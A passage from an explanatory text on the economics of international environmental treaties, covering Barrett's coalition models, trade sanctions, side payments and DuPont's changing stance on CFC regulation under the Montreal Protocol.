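Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, gives a more extreme example. If abating costs a state 149 and gives every state a benefit of 1, all 150 states in the world will sign, but each gains only 1. If the cost is 4 and the benefit is 3, only two states will sign, however many states exist. Ozone did not fit this pattern for rich countries. Barrett argues that every industrial country's own benefit from abating (*b*) exceeded its cost (*c*), as Sunstein's figures suggest was true for the United States.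 The harder tasks were to attract poorer countries and to stop production from moving to states outside the treaty.

The model does not predict which states will sign, and each state would prefer that others sign instead. It also does not guarantee that a treaty will form. Kováč and Schmidt (2019), in *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model*, point out that there is another equilibrium in which nobody abates. If so few states have joined that one more would make no difference, no state has a reason to join next.

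Barrett also used the model to revisit the dispute between Chayes and Chayes and Downs and colleagues over compliance. Even if states always keep the treaties they sign, as Chayes and Chayes broadly expect, only three of the ten states sign in the example with *b* at 3. A signatory that cheats can do no more harm than one that leaves, so a treaty that can deter states from leaving can also deter cheating. Barrett concluded that the limit on cooperation is free riding by states that never join, and that norms of compliance do little to reduce it.

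### When states choose how much to cut

States can usually choose how much to cut pollution, and each further cut tends to cost more than the last. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies agreements under these conditions. In its first model, the signatories choose their cuts together, and the other states then choose theirs in response.

A chapter published by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, gives a simple example with ten countries. Each unit of abatement is worth the same, but a country's costs rise with the square of what it abates. Without a treaty, each country abates 40 units and their net benefits total 38,000. In the stable treaty, three countries abate 120 units each, the others stay at 40, and total net benefits rise to 57,200. A fourth country would stay out because it would earn 6,200 outside the treaty and 5,600 inside it. If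 all ten cooperated, each would abate 400 units and total net benefits would be 200,000. Under these assumptions, the stable treaty has three signatories whenever there are at least three countries, so it matters less as the number of countries grows.

In a fuller version the benefits of abatement also taper off. As the signatories do more, further cuts become less valuable to the outsiders, who do less. Suppose that the world gains nothing from abating more than 100 units in total. With ten states, the model gives these results for two different costs:

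| | Marginal cost rises as fast as the world's marginal benefit falls | Marginal cost rises a tenth as fast |
|---|---|---|
| **States that sign** | 3 | 6 |
| **Total abatement without a treaty** | 50 | 91 |
| **Total abatement with the treaty** | 55 | 92 |
| **Total abatement if all ten cooperate** | 91 | 99 |

Marginal cost is what one more unit of abatement costs a state, and marginal benefit is what that unit is worth. In the first case, the three signatories raise their combined abatement from 15 units to 24, but the seven outsiders lower theirs from 35 to 31. In the second case, abatement is cheap and twice as many states sign, but the treaty adds only one unit because states would have done nearly all of the abatement without it.

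The number of signatories depends heavily on such assumptions. The FAO chapter lists four versions of the model, in which the stable coalition ranges from no states to all of them. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza note in *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first* that an earlier model with quadratic costs and benefits allowed at most four signatories, as long as every country's emissions stayed above zero. Moving first helps signatories because they can set their cuts knowing how outsiders will respond. The stable coalition is smaller if all countries choose their emissions at the same time.

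Diamantoudi and colleagues let countries choose emissions and clean-up separately. They found that coalitions could include every country when clean-up was very cheap, but then each country would have done about as much on its own. When clean-up was expensive, large coalitions required countries to have negative emissions, which they ruled out. The figure of three or four is therefore sensitive to modelling assumptions, but the finding that wide participation rarely goes with large gains has held up better. However, these models assume that all states are identical, which is unrealistic.

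Membership figures fit the finding reasonably well. *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems* (Finus, 2004) reports that in the early 2000s, 186 states belonged to the UN's framework convention on climate change, which set no specific limits, but only 38 industrialised countries had accepted emission ceilings under Kyoto. Europe's framework convention on air pollution had 48 parties, and the Helsinki Protocol on sulphur had 22. The Montreal Protocol had 181 members, while a 1997 amendment to it had 63. The last comparison is the weakest, since governments had had ten years less to ratify the amendment. Finus also reports that the few studies of the question found that states made about the same cuts under these treaties as they would have made out of self-interest.

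### Punishments that states would carry out

So far each state has chosen only once, but real governments deal with each other year after year and can punish cheats later. In the ten-state example with *b* at 3, each state gets 23.5 a year if all ten abate. Suppose they agree to stop abating for ever if anybody cheats, a strategy that game theorists call Grim. A cheat would get 27 in the first year and nothing afterwards, so it would end up worse off. This threat works for any number of states, as long as they care enough about the future. In the version where ten countries abate 40 units each, FAO calculates that the threat works at any annual discount rate up to 100 per cent.

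Under Grim, once a state has cheated, the states get nothing each year, even though they could agree to forget the offence and get 23.5 again. They would probably do so, since diplomats can always call another meeting, and a government that expected forgiveness would have little reason to fear the threat. Barrett therefore requires punishments to be renegotiation-proof, meaning that the states imposing a punishment must not all prefer to drop it and start cooperating again.

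Barrett examines a milder strategy called Getting-Even, in which a state that cheats for one period must then abate for one period while the others do not. With *b* at 3, each punisher gains 3 from the cheat's abatement and does not abate itself. With three states, going straight back to full cooperation would give each of them 2.5, so they prefer to punish. With four, it would give each of them 5.5, so they would rather forgive. Full cooperation can therefore last among three states, the number that sign the treaty in the one-off game, but not among four. With *b* at 1, the limit is seven in both games. Barrett proves that, under his assumptions, no other strategy can sustain full cooperation among more states.

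Repetition helps more under other assumptions. In one of FAO's versions, each unit of abatement costs the same but brings less benefit than the last. No coalition is stable in the one-off game, but in the repeated game up to 67 states can sustain full cooperation. Lowering the unit cost from 0.99 to 0.65 raises the limit to 102 states, but cuts the gains from cooperation by more than half because states then abate more on their own. The calculation covers only full cooperation and doesn't predict what a group larger than the limit would achieve instead.

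It also matters whether governments are this ready to forgive. Barrett thinks it would be inconsistent to assume that they can negotiate a treaty once but never again after a breach. This is a good argument against Grim, but it is less convincing as a prediction that states will always forgive when forgiving suits them, since a government may want to show other states that it carries out its threats.

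### Four ways to get a larger coalition

The economists Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens (1997) reached a more hopeful result by changing the assumption about what happens when a state leaves. In their model, the remaining members break up and each does what is best for itself alone, instead of carrying on as a smaller group. According to Barrett, they showed that in certain circumstances states can share the costs and benefits so that no group of them would want to reject the deal. Game theorists say such a deal lies in the core.

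In the ten-state example with *b* at 3, a state that left would see its payoff fall from 23.5 to 0, so none would leave. But the other nine could still get 20.5 each by continuing to abate, and it is hard to see why they would all give that up to punish one state. Chander and Tulkens make a good case that acceptable terms exist, but a weaker one that states would keep to them.

A state considering leaving might still worry that others would follow. Some economists have studied governments that look several moves ahead. Suppose that nine states have signed and *b* is 3. If one left, two more would then gain by leaving, and the group would settle at six. The first state would get 18 as an outsider, less than the 20.5 it gets as a member, so it stays. With this foresight, nine of the ten states can form a stable coalition, although groups of three or six would also be stable. When *b* is 1,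 the stable coalition still has seven members. Foresight therefore helps where the gains are large, but only if governments trust a long chain of predictions about each other.

Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, replaced the assumption that signatories maximise their joint welfare with one in which each gives its partners' welfare less weight than its own. They liken this to the Paris Agreement of 2015, which lets each country set its own commitments, and see the Kyoto Protocol as closer to full cooperation. In their model, looser agreements attracted more members and, although they ended sooner, produced more welfare overall.

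The same idea increases the number of signatories in the ten-state example. Suppose *b* is 3 and each signatory values a partner's benefit at a fifth of its own. Each signatory then values its own abatement at 3, plus 0.6 for each partner, which exceeds the cost of 6.5 only if it has at least six partners. Seven states sign instead of three, and total welfare rises from 70.5 to 164.5. The drawback is that three such states would reject a deal that would make all three better off.

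In Kováč and Schmidt's model, states that fail to agree can try again later, but once a group signs, the treaty is permanent. Suppose in the same example that everyone expects nine states to sign next year if this year's talks fail, and that chance will decide which state stays out. Each state can then expect an average of 21.15 a year. If it values next year's payoff at 95 per cent of this year's, waiting is worth about 20.1 a year to it. Signing now with eight partners is worth 20.5, so all nine sign. If one dropped out, the other eight would get only 17.5 each by signing, so they would wait. A state that walks away therefore only delays the treaty and cannot free ride on it.

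Kováč and Schmidt acknowledge that models like theirs are sensitive to small details. Their result differs from that of Battaglini and Harstad (2016) because the two models treat short-term agreements slightly differently. Battaglini and Harstad found large coalitions only when countries also invested in green technology that the treaty could not regulate. Kováč and Schmidt reply that real negotiations may be just as sensitive, which might explain why the Paris talks succeeded and the Copenhagen talks failed. That could be true, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because either outcome would fit it.

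In all four accounts, a large coalition holds together because its members would not settle for a slightly smaller one. Barrett assumes they would, and the Kyoto Protocol supports him. When the United States, the world's largest economy, withdrew in 2001, the other parties went ahead without it rather than breaking up or holding out for a better treaty. One case cannot settle the matter, and some of those parties had promised very little, as Sunstein argued.

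### Catastrophe at a known threshold

Free riding is less tempting when one missing contribution could bring disaster. Suppose that each of the ten states, still with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 6.5, will lose 20 unless at least eight abate. If seven are already abating, the eighth pays 6.5 to gain 1 and avoid losing 20. It will do so without any threat from the others because, as Barrett puts it in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces an agreement". If nobody else is abating, though, a state that abates pays 6.5 to gain 1 and still loses 20. The prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination game, and a treaty only needs to assure enough states that the others will act.

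If the states do not know where the threshold is, and any number from six to ten is equally likely, each additional state that abates within that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by a fifth. That reduction is worth 4 to the state. Adding the ordinary benefit of 1 gives 5, which is less than the cost of 6.5. So each state leaves abatement to the others, even though the ten together would gain 50 from each additional state that abates. If the threshold can only be seven, eight or nine, one more state reduces the chance by a third. With the ordinary benefit, that is worth about 7.7 to the state, which is more than the cost, so cooperation can survive. Uncertainty about the size of the loss matters much less. A loss that is equally likely to be 10 or 30 has the same average as a certain loss of 20, so a state that goes by averages would make the same choice.

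Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested these ideas with laboratory experiments in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. In experiments of this kind, each player in a group receives some money and decides how much of it to spend on imaginary emission cuts. If the group's total falls short of a threshold, every player suffers a large loss. Barrett and Dannenberg found that a known threshold virtually assured successful cooperation, even when players were unsure how much they stood to lose. Success was no longer virtually assured when players were unsure where the threshold lay.

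A follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied how uncertain the threshold was. The theory predicts that collective action succeeds when uncertainty is below a certain level and fails when it is above, as in the examples above. Behaviour in the laboratory changed sharply around that level, as predicted.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews the wider set of experiments. Groups usually stay on the safe side of the threshold when they know where it is, and almost always cross it when they do not. Players facing an uncertain threshold pledge less than they propose and then contribute less than they pledge. But they still contribute more than players who face no threshold, so warnings of danger seem to help somewhat.

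These results suggest that talk of dangerous limits will help climate negotiators less than they might hope. In the Copenhagen Accord, governments recognised the scientific view that warming should stay below 2 °C (Barrett and Dannenberg 2013), but agreeing on a number does not reveal where the danger begins. Barrett told Climate Central, a climate news organisation, that uncertainty would have to fall almost to zero before states lost their incentive to do too little, and that science could not reduce it that far. His experiments with Dannenberg allow for some uncertainty, so "almost to zero" may be too strict. But the experimenters could tell players the exact rules they faced, which nobody can do for governments.

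### Free riding or politics at home

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger doubt that free riding explains climate policy. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), they reviewed statistics, archives and interviews with policymakers, and found the evidence for free riding weak given how influential the theory is. They argue that climate policy depends mainly on conflict within countries between those who would gain from it and those who would lose. A government acts when supporters of climate policy are strong enough at home, and stalls when coal producers, heavy industry or other opponents can block it.

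Aklin and Mildenberger argue that if free riding were the main obstacle, governments would match what others do, and would do little when no treaty restrains free riders. They find neither pattern in the record. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) criticised this argument, and *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (Aklin and Mildenberger 2023) defends it.

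The models in this section give some reason to doubt the two tests. In the simplest model, a state outside the treaty does best by not abating, whatever others do, so free riders have no reason to match other states' abatement. In models where the benefits of abatement taper off, states abate a fair amount without a treaty and cut back as others abate more. A government that acts alone and ignores its neighbours may therefore still be free riding, because it may do less than it would if it counted the harm to other countries. Showing this would require an estimate of what it would otherwise have done, which cannot be observed. The Oslo-Potsdam score has the same problem. The tests therefore do not refute the theory, but Aklin and Mildenberger are right that its supporters have relied on it more than the evidence allows.

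Some of the record fits both explanations. The US Senate's 1997 vote against exempting developing countries looks like concern about free riders, but senators who wanted to protect industries in their own states also had reason to complain about China and India.

The two explanations can also work together. In the models, *b* and *c* are benefits and costs to a whole country, but a government may give more weight to the people who could vote it out or fund its opponents. If a cut would help most citizens a little and ruin one well-organised industry, the government may act as though *c* were much higher than the cost to the whole country. Compensating that industry, or waiting for it to shrink, might then do more to bring the country into a treaty than any threat from the other members.

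## Trade restrictions, payments and entry thresholds

In the ten-state example, each state's costs and benefits are fixed, but negotiators can write treaty terms that change them. In the Montreal Protocol, they barred members from trading in the controlled chemicals with non-members, delayed the treaty's start until large consumers had ratified it, and gave developing countries extra time to comply. Three years later they added a fund to pay those countries' costs.

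### The ban on trade with outsiders

Under *Article 4* of the original Montreal Protocol, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), members had one year from the treaty's start to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-members. They also had to list products containing these chemicals and ban their import from non-members. From 1993 developing-country members could no longer export the chemicals to non-members, and UNEP's current *Article 4* applies the export ban to every member. Members also promised not to subsidise or insure exports of equipment that would help a non-member make the chemicals.

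A state that stayed out therefore lost suppliers, customers and help with building its own factories. It could escape the import bans if a meeting of the parties found that it was keeping to the treaty's limits and had supplied the data to show it, so the penalty fell on states that refused to cut back. Under the current text, a state that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-member for that chemical, so the threat of restrictions applies again each time the parties add a chemical. The parties have also extended the trade restrictions to hydrofluorocarbons.

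The ten-state example shows what such a ban does to the decision to join. As before, cutting costs a state 6.5 and gives every state 3. Suppose now that trade in the controlled goods between any two states is worth 1 a year to each of them, and that members stop this trade with outsiders. Suppose also that members must cut however few of them there are. A state that joins pays 6.5, gains 3 from its own cuts, regains its trade with the members and loses its trade with the remaining outsiders. If *m* other states are already members, its gain from joining is

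$$3 - 6.5 + m - (9 - m) = 2m - 12.5$$

| Other states already in | Gain from joining, no trade ban | Gain from joining, with trade ban |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | −3.5 | −12.5 |
| **3** | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| **6** | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| **7** | −3.5 | 1.5 |
| **9** | −3.5 | 5.5 |

Without the ban, joining leaves a state 3.5 worse off whatever the others do. With the ban, that loss shrinks as membership grows and eventually becomes a gain. Once eight states have joined, no member gains by leaving and the other two gain by joining. With six or fewer members, every state would rather be outside, so the treaty collapses. The ban therefore turns membership into a coordination game with two stable outcomes, everybody in or nobody in, and a tipping point between them. However, a member that stopped cutting without being noticed would still gain 3.5.

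The ban also reduces leakage, which is the shift of a restricted activity to states or firms outside the agreement. A chemical company that moves its plant to a non-member can't ship the product back to its old customers in member states. It can sell only in non-member states, and that market shrinks each time a state joins. A non-member with a large population can still produce for its own people, which became important for China and India.

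### Getting past the tipping point

In the example, a state that joined first and alone would lose 12.5. Requiring a minimum number of ratifications before the treaty enters into force removes this risk. With a minimum of eight, a state that ratifies early loses nothing if too few others follow. Once the eighth state ratifies, each member gets 24 from the eight states' cuts, pays 6.5 and gives up 2 in trade, which leaves it 15.5 better off than with no treaty.

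Under UNEP's *Article 16*, the Montreal Protocol needed at least eleven ratifications to enter into force, from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. The second condition mattered more, because it prevented eleven small states from starting the treaty and meant that, once it started, an outsider was cut off from most of the world market. By the parties' second meeting, in London, the 60 members made or used more than 90 per cent of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). But about a hundred members of the United Nations had still not joined, and two of the newly industrialising countries among them had over a third of the world's people.

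Ratification dates alone cannot show whether each ratification made the next more likely, since many governments may ratify at about the same time because they have all read the same alarming science. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, modelled ratification as a game in which every government decides in each period whether to join, and the net benefit of membership rises over time. Benefits that members give one another speed up ratification, because each new member makes joining more attractive. Economists call such decisions strategic complements. The decisions are strategic substitutes when benefits spill over to outsiders, which slows ratification because each new member makes waiting more attractive.

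Wagner used ratification dates to estimate which effect was stronger for the Montreal Protocol, European trade agreements and German investment treaties. The title of an earlier talk on the ozone case, *Strategic Complementarity in a Dynamic Game of Timing* (2012), points to the first effect, the one a trade ban should produce. Such an estimate depends on how well the model captures the rise in benefits that would have happened anyway. If substitutes became cheaper faster than the model assumes, states that were all responding to the price would seem to be following one another.

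### Time and money for developing countries

*Article 5* of the original Montreal Protocol allowed a developing country to postpone its cuts for ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year. In the meantime, it could increase its use up to that limit. The allowance was generous for a populous country, since a billion people at 0.3 kilograms each would use 300,000 tonnes a year. By 1993, consumption in the countries with this right had risen by 54 per cent overall, according to UNEP's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

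The delay was not enough for many developing countries. At the London meeting, one representative complained that these countries had to keep their consumption 70 per cent below that of developed countries, and that the quota on chemicals had forced them to turn investors away. India's representative said the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries.

China and India were also less exposed to a trade ban than most countries, because they could make these goods at home for their enormous domestic markets. Suppose one of the ten states is similarly less exposed and values its trade with each partner at only 0.2. If all nine others are in the treaty, joining gives it 3 from its own cuts and 1.8 in restored trade but costs it 6.5, so it would be 1.7 worse off and stays out. A payment of slightly more than 1.7 would bring it in. That is about 0.2 from each of the other nine,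 and each of them would gain 3 from the new member's cuts. Without the trade ban, the payment would have to exceed 3.5. A sanction that is too weak to make a state join can therefore still reduce the payment needed to bring it in.

The parties agreed on such payments in London in 1990. Under UNEP's *Article 10*, the Multilateral Fund meets "all agreed incremental costs" of developing countries, the extra expense of complying with the treaty. Developed countries contribute according to the scale used for their United Nations dues, and this money must be additional to other aid. If the parties cannot reach consensus on the fund, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the qualifying developing countries and a majority of the other parties, so neither group can spend or withhold the money over the other's objection.

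Donors tied the amount of funding to which countries joined. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the fund could reach $240 million in its first three years, with a quarter of it from the United States. The Multilateral Fund lists an initial budget of $160 million for those years.

After the London meeting adopted the changes, the delegates of China and India said they would recommend the amended treaty to their governments. China deposited its accession on 14 June 1991. Days later, the head of UNEP told a meeting of the parties that China's accession would mean raising the fund to $200 million, and one delegation immediately announced a larger contribution (UNEP, *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, 1991). India attended that meeting as a non-member and joined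 in 1992. In December 1992, a British minister described it as a $240 million fund, according to Hansard (1992), the record of the British Parliament.

This sequence is good evidence that money mattered to the Chinese and Indian governments. *The road ahead*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, calls the fund pivotal in getting developing countries to ratify. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) also credits the treaty's success to the bargain between developed and developing countries over the fund and technology transfer. But the trade restrictions were already in force when China and India negotiated, so their accession cannot show what payments alone would have achieved. The same is true of the thirteen developing countries that joined in the year after the London meeting.

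### What the payments did not solve

Barrett thinks that payments alone have virtually no effect on how much cooperation states can sustain if the states can rely only on punishments they would really carry out. Payments can make a deal attractive to a state that would otherwise lose by it, but they do not stop a state from enjoying the results while others pay. In the example, each of the nine members gains 3 from the tenth state's cuts and owes about 0.2 for them, but it would gain slightly more if the other eight covered its share.

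In Barrett's view, the fund therefore "ratcheted up" the cooperation problem. Rich countries no longer had to worry much about each other's emissions, because it was in each country's own interest to cut its emissions. Instead, they had to get each other to pay for cuts in poor countries, and these payments were themselves a public good.

The fund's first months support him. By June 1991 it had received $12.7 million, about half of what it would have received by then if the initial budget had been paid in evenly. The European Community had also said that it could not contribute as a body, which slightly raised the other donors' shares. Yet rich countries kept paying, and the parties set budgets of $510 million for 1994–1996 and $540 million for 1997–1999. These sums were tiny compared with the benefits that American officials expected from the treaty, which may be why free riding on the payments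 never became serious enough to make the fund fail.

Money also took time to have an effect. The projects the fund had approved by the mid-1990s were supposed to eliminate about 84,000 tonnes of chemicals, weighted by how much ozone each destroys. Down To Earth puts the amount eliminated by the end of 1996 at 20,487 tonnes, about a quarter.

In Barrett's account, the fund's payments also helped by making the trade ban acceptable. Some countries harm the environment but have little to gain from protecting it, and threatening them with sanctions may be effective but unfair. If the members offer to pay such a country's costs, they can more easily justify punishing it for refusing.

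### The return of CFC-11

The trade ban applies to states that have not accepted the treaty's controls, so it did not cover the illegal CFC-11 production in China that came to light in 2018. China had by then been a member for 27 years.

Scientists discovered it by measuring the air. They can estimate global emissions of a gas from its concentration and the rate at which it breaks down, without relying on government reports. *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* recounts that Montzka and colleagues estimated emissions at 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2016, about 13,000 more than in 2012. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, traced the gas to Chinese makers of polyurethane foam, and atmospheric research published in 2019 also pointed to east Asia.

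By 2019 and 2020 emissions had fallen to about 45,000 tonnes a year, a third below the 2014–2016 level. The unexpected emissions had by then totalled between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes, and the new foam holds an estimated 146,000 to 1.3 million tonnes that can still escape. Because these ranges are so wide, atmospheric measurements seem better suited to exposing a large breach than to establishing its exact size. The first published report came about six years after the rise began.

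The case fits Chayes and Chayes's explanation better than their critics'. Companies broke the rules, outsiders exposed them, and the Chinese government cracked down. Fear of trade restrictions or a damaged reputation may have encouraged the crackdown, but the sequence of events gives no way to distinguish these motives from a government's ordinary interest in enforcing its own law. A 2023 workshop on the treaty's enforcement called for wider atmospheric monitoring, stricter reporting, working licence systems and independent checks on importers and exporters.

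### Whether members would carry out the threat

A trade ban hurts the states that impose it as well as their target, so an outsider may suspect that they are bluffing. Barrett argues that the Montreal ban was credible because of leakage, the shift of production to states outside the treaty. Members have a reason to impose a ban when leakage would hurt them more than losing the trade. Suppose that nine of ten states are members and that trade with the tenth is worth 1 to each. If open trade would let the tenth state take over enough production to cancel one member's cuts, each member would lose 3 by continuing to trade and only 1 by stopping, so the members, deciding together, would impose the ban. If leakage would cancel only a fifth of one member's cuts, each would lose 0.6 by continuing, and they would rather keep trading.

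When Russia, a member, warned that it would not comply, the other parties hinted that they would impose the same trade restrictions on it, and Barrett reports that the hint worked. But it is generally hard to prove that a threat worked, because a successful threat never has to be carried out. For example, the parties never needed to ban products that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them. That could mean that the threat was strong enough, or that states had other reasons to join.

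Barrett doubted in 1999 that trade sanctions would also work for climate change. Almost all production emits greenhouse gases, so members would have to restrict trade very broadly, which might damage the world trading system. Setting a border charge would require estimating the emissions from producing each traded good, which he considered virtually impossible. He also thought that even the Montreal Protocol's trade ban probably broke trade rules against discrimination, although no country had complained.

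The economist William Nordhaus proposed a way around the measurement problem in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club would agree on a target carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon was emitted in making them. In his model of the world's main economies, coalitions without such a penalty were stable only if they cut emissions very little, much as in Barrett's models. With small tariffs, a large coalition that made substantial cuts was stable.

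A modest tariff is also more credible than a ban, because a large importer can gain from a tariff if foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its business, though retaliation could wipe out that gain. The club also has a tipping point, because a few small economies could not put much pressure on anyone. The model does not explain why large economies would join first.

The European Union has attempted the calculation that Barrett thought impractical, but only for a short list of goods. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity, and moved from reporting to a financial charge on 1 January 2026. Importers have to buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods, at a price linked to that of EU emission permits. Certificates for goods imported in 2026 are due to go on sale in February 2027. Importers can deduct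 a carbon price that the producer has already paid abroad. The charge starts low because European producers still get many permits free, and it is designed to rise as the EU withdraws the free permits.

This gives other governments a reason to price carbon themselves, since they would then collect money that would otherwise go to Europe. But the charge puts far less pressure on them than Nordhaus's tariff would. A steelmaker pays only on what it sells to the EU, and a company with several plants can supply the EU from its cleanest plant and sell the rest of its steel elsewhere. The EU has good reason to keep the charge, because without it European firms that pay for their emissions would lose sales to foreign firms that do not. The same worry about leakage made the Montreal ban credible, but the EU charge only evens out costs between producers.

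## Concentrated industries and available substitutes

Trade bans and payments act on governments, but companies made the CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, count fewer than six major producers. The largest, the American chemical company DuPont, had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's in the mid-1970s. Having few producers and having substitutes to sell are separate influences on a treaty and can have opposite effects, but people often combine them when they explain the Montreal Protocol.

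An activity is easier to monitor and bargain over when it has few producers. For example, DuPont worked through its trade association to help develop a reliable system for reporting how much CFC the industry made. But an industry with few firms can also organise opposition more easily. Suppose a rule would cost an industry $100 million, and a $10 million lobbying campaign would stop it. If five equal firms share the loss, each would lose $20 million, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign. If ten thousand equal firms share it, each would lose $10,000, and none would pay for the campaign alone.

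A harmful product is easier to give up if there is a substitute that does the same job without the harm at a tolerable cost. A producer that expects to sell the substitute may also come to support regulation. Without a substitute, the few producers in a concentrated industry may just be well-organised opponents of regulation, which is roughly what governments faced over CFCs until 1986.

### DuPont from 1974 to 1988

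When Rowland and Molina published their theory in 1974, CFCs were a billion-dollar-a-year product. DuPont and other companies put $3–5 million into academic research on the theory, and DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. It promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. It said industries tied to CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. *Du Pont*, a critical case study of the company, reports that a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman in 1975 calling the theory "a science fiction tale".

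Companies that used CFCs began dropping them before the American government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other consumer companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. After the ban, American manufacturers had excess capacity, and CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. European producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that the American companies lost about 20 per cent of the world market.

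DuPont had meanwhile been looking for replacements. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) puts its spending on the search at some $70 million in the second half of the 1970s. Its scientists identified several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive. In 1980, when the EPA proposed to extend controls beyond aerosols, DuPont helped to set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users. The pressure soon eased anyway, because the US National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of future ozone loss to 2–4 per cent and the Reagan administration had little sympathy for new regulation. DuPont stopped funding the research. Richard Heckert, who later chaired the company, wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

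Two things changed this. In 1985 British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. And according to *Clean Air Warrior*, by the environmental group NRDC, the group had sued the EPA and reached a settlement that required the agency to decide on domestic CFC production by 1986. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists modelled the effect of growing production on the ozone layer and found significant losses in almost every scenario. They advised the company that production should not rise above its existing level. One of them also believed that strict American rules were coming unless the industry acted first. DuPont announced its support for international limits that September, and it also revived its research on substitutes that year.

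At this point DuPont supported a cap rather than a ban. EPA officials wanted to end production within ten years, while DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years. DuPont backed the Montreal Protocol's 50 per cent cut once American officials had assured it that the treaty would give European producers no advantage. It preferred that cut to a faster phase-out in the United States alone.

In March 1988, six months after governments signed the protocol, a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Hoechst, Germany's biggest producer, endorsed an eventual phase-out that December and in 1994 became the first chemical company to end production. The parties agreed in London in 1990 to phase CFCs out by 2000. By 1991 DuPont executives were urging the EPA to speed up the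 phase-out, and President George H. W. Bush then moved the American deadline to the end of 1995.

### Why a producer would support a ban

DuPont attributed its 1988 decision to science. One of its officials told Congress that nobody involved had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had no need to, because it had worked out its commercial position two years earlier. The most common CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12, earned little, and large customers got substantial discounts. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. They were also difficult to make, so fewer firms would compete. Customers would not pay such prices while CFCs were still on sale, so only governments could create the market. Most users could absorb the increase, because the CFC in a refrigerator was a small part of its price.

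A company could profit from a ban even if it then sold far fewer tonnes. Suppose, using invented figures, that it sells 100 tonnes of a CFC at $1,000 a tonne with a 5 per cent profit margin, earning $5,000. After the ban it sells only 40 tonnes of a substitute, but at $7,000 a tonne with a 15 per cent margin, earning $42,000. This gain depends on rivals being unable to sell the old product, so a company that expected strict rules at home had good reason to want the same rules abroad.

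In *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, Oye and Maxwell (1994) generalise from cases like this one. They argue that regulation works best when the regulated companies get something tangible from it. In what they call Stiglerian situations, after the economist George Stigler, the regulated companies benefit and the costs are spread across many people, so the companies lobby for the rules and the rules tend to last. In Olsonian situations, after the economist Mancur Olson, the benefits are spread across many people and the costs fall on a few, who therefore have a strong incentive to oppose the rules. CFCs looked Olsonian in 1975 and Stiglerian by 1988, though the chemicals and most of the companies were the same.

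DuPont changed its position on regulating CFCs when the ozone hole made regulation likely, and the profit motive does not explain that timing. The company knew of possible substitutes by the late 1970s, when CFCs were already earning little, yet it closed its research programme and fought the EPA. Profit better explains the kind of regulation DuPont wanted once it had changed its position. Maxwell and Briscoe similarly treat political pressure, science and commercial interest as all necessary.

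Another popular explanation, that DuPont's patents on CFCs were running out, looks wrong. *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith 1998) dates their expiry to the 1940s, and DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence.

DuPont could also survive being wrong, since CFCs brought in only 2.2 per cent of its revenue in 1986, according to figures in Dugoua's *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023), and about 0.5 per cent of Hoechst's turnover in the late 1980s. A company that made only CFCs would have been betting its existence. The bet did go partly wrong, because Congress taxed the windfall profits on the remaining CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes, and many electronics manufacturers found ways to do without CFCs or the substitutes.

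### Did the substitutes come first?

Sunstein wrote that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives when governments negotiated the protocol, a claim newspapers have often repeated. If it is right, the treaty mainly formalized a change already under way, and it had less effect than its reputation suggests. The claim has some support, since DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth.

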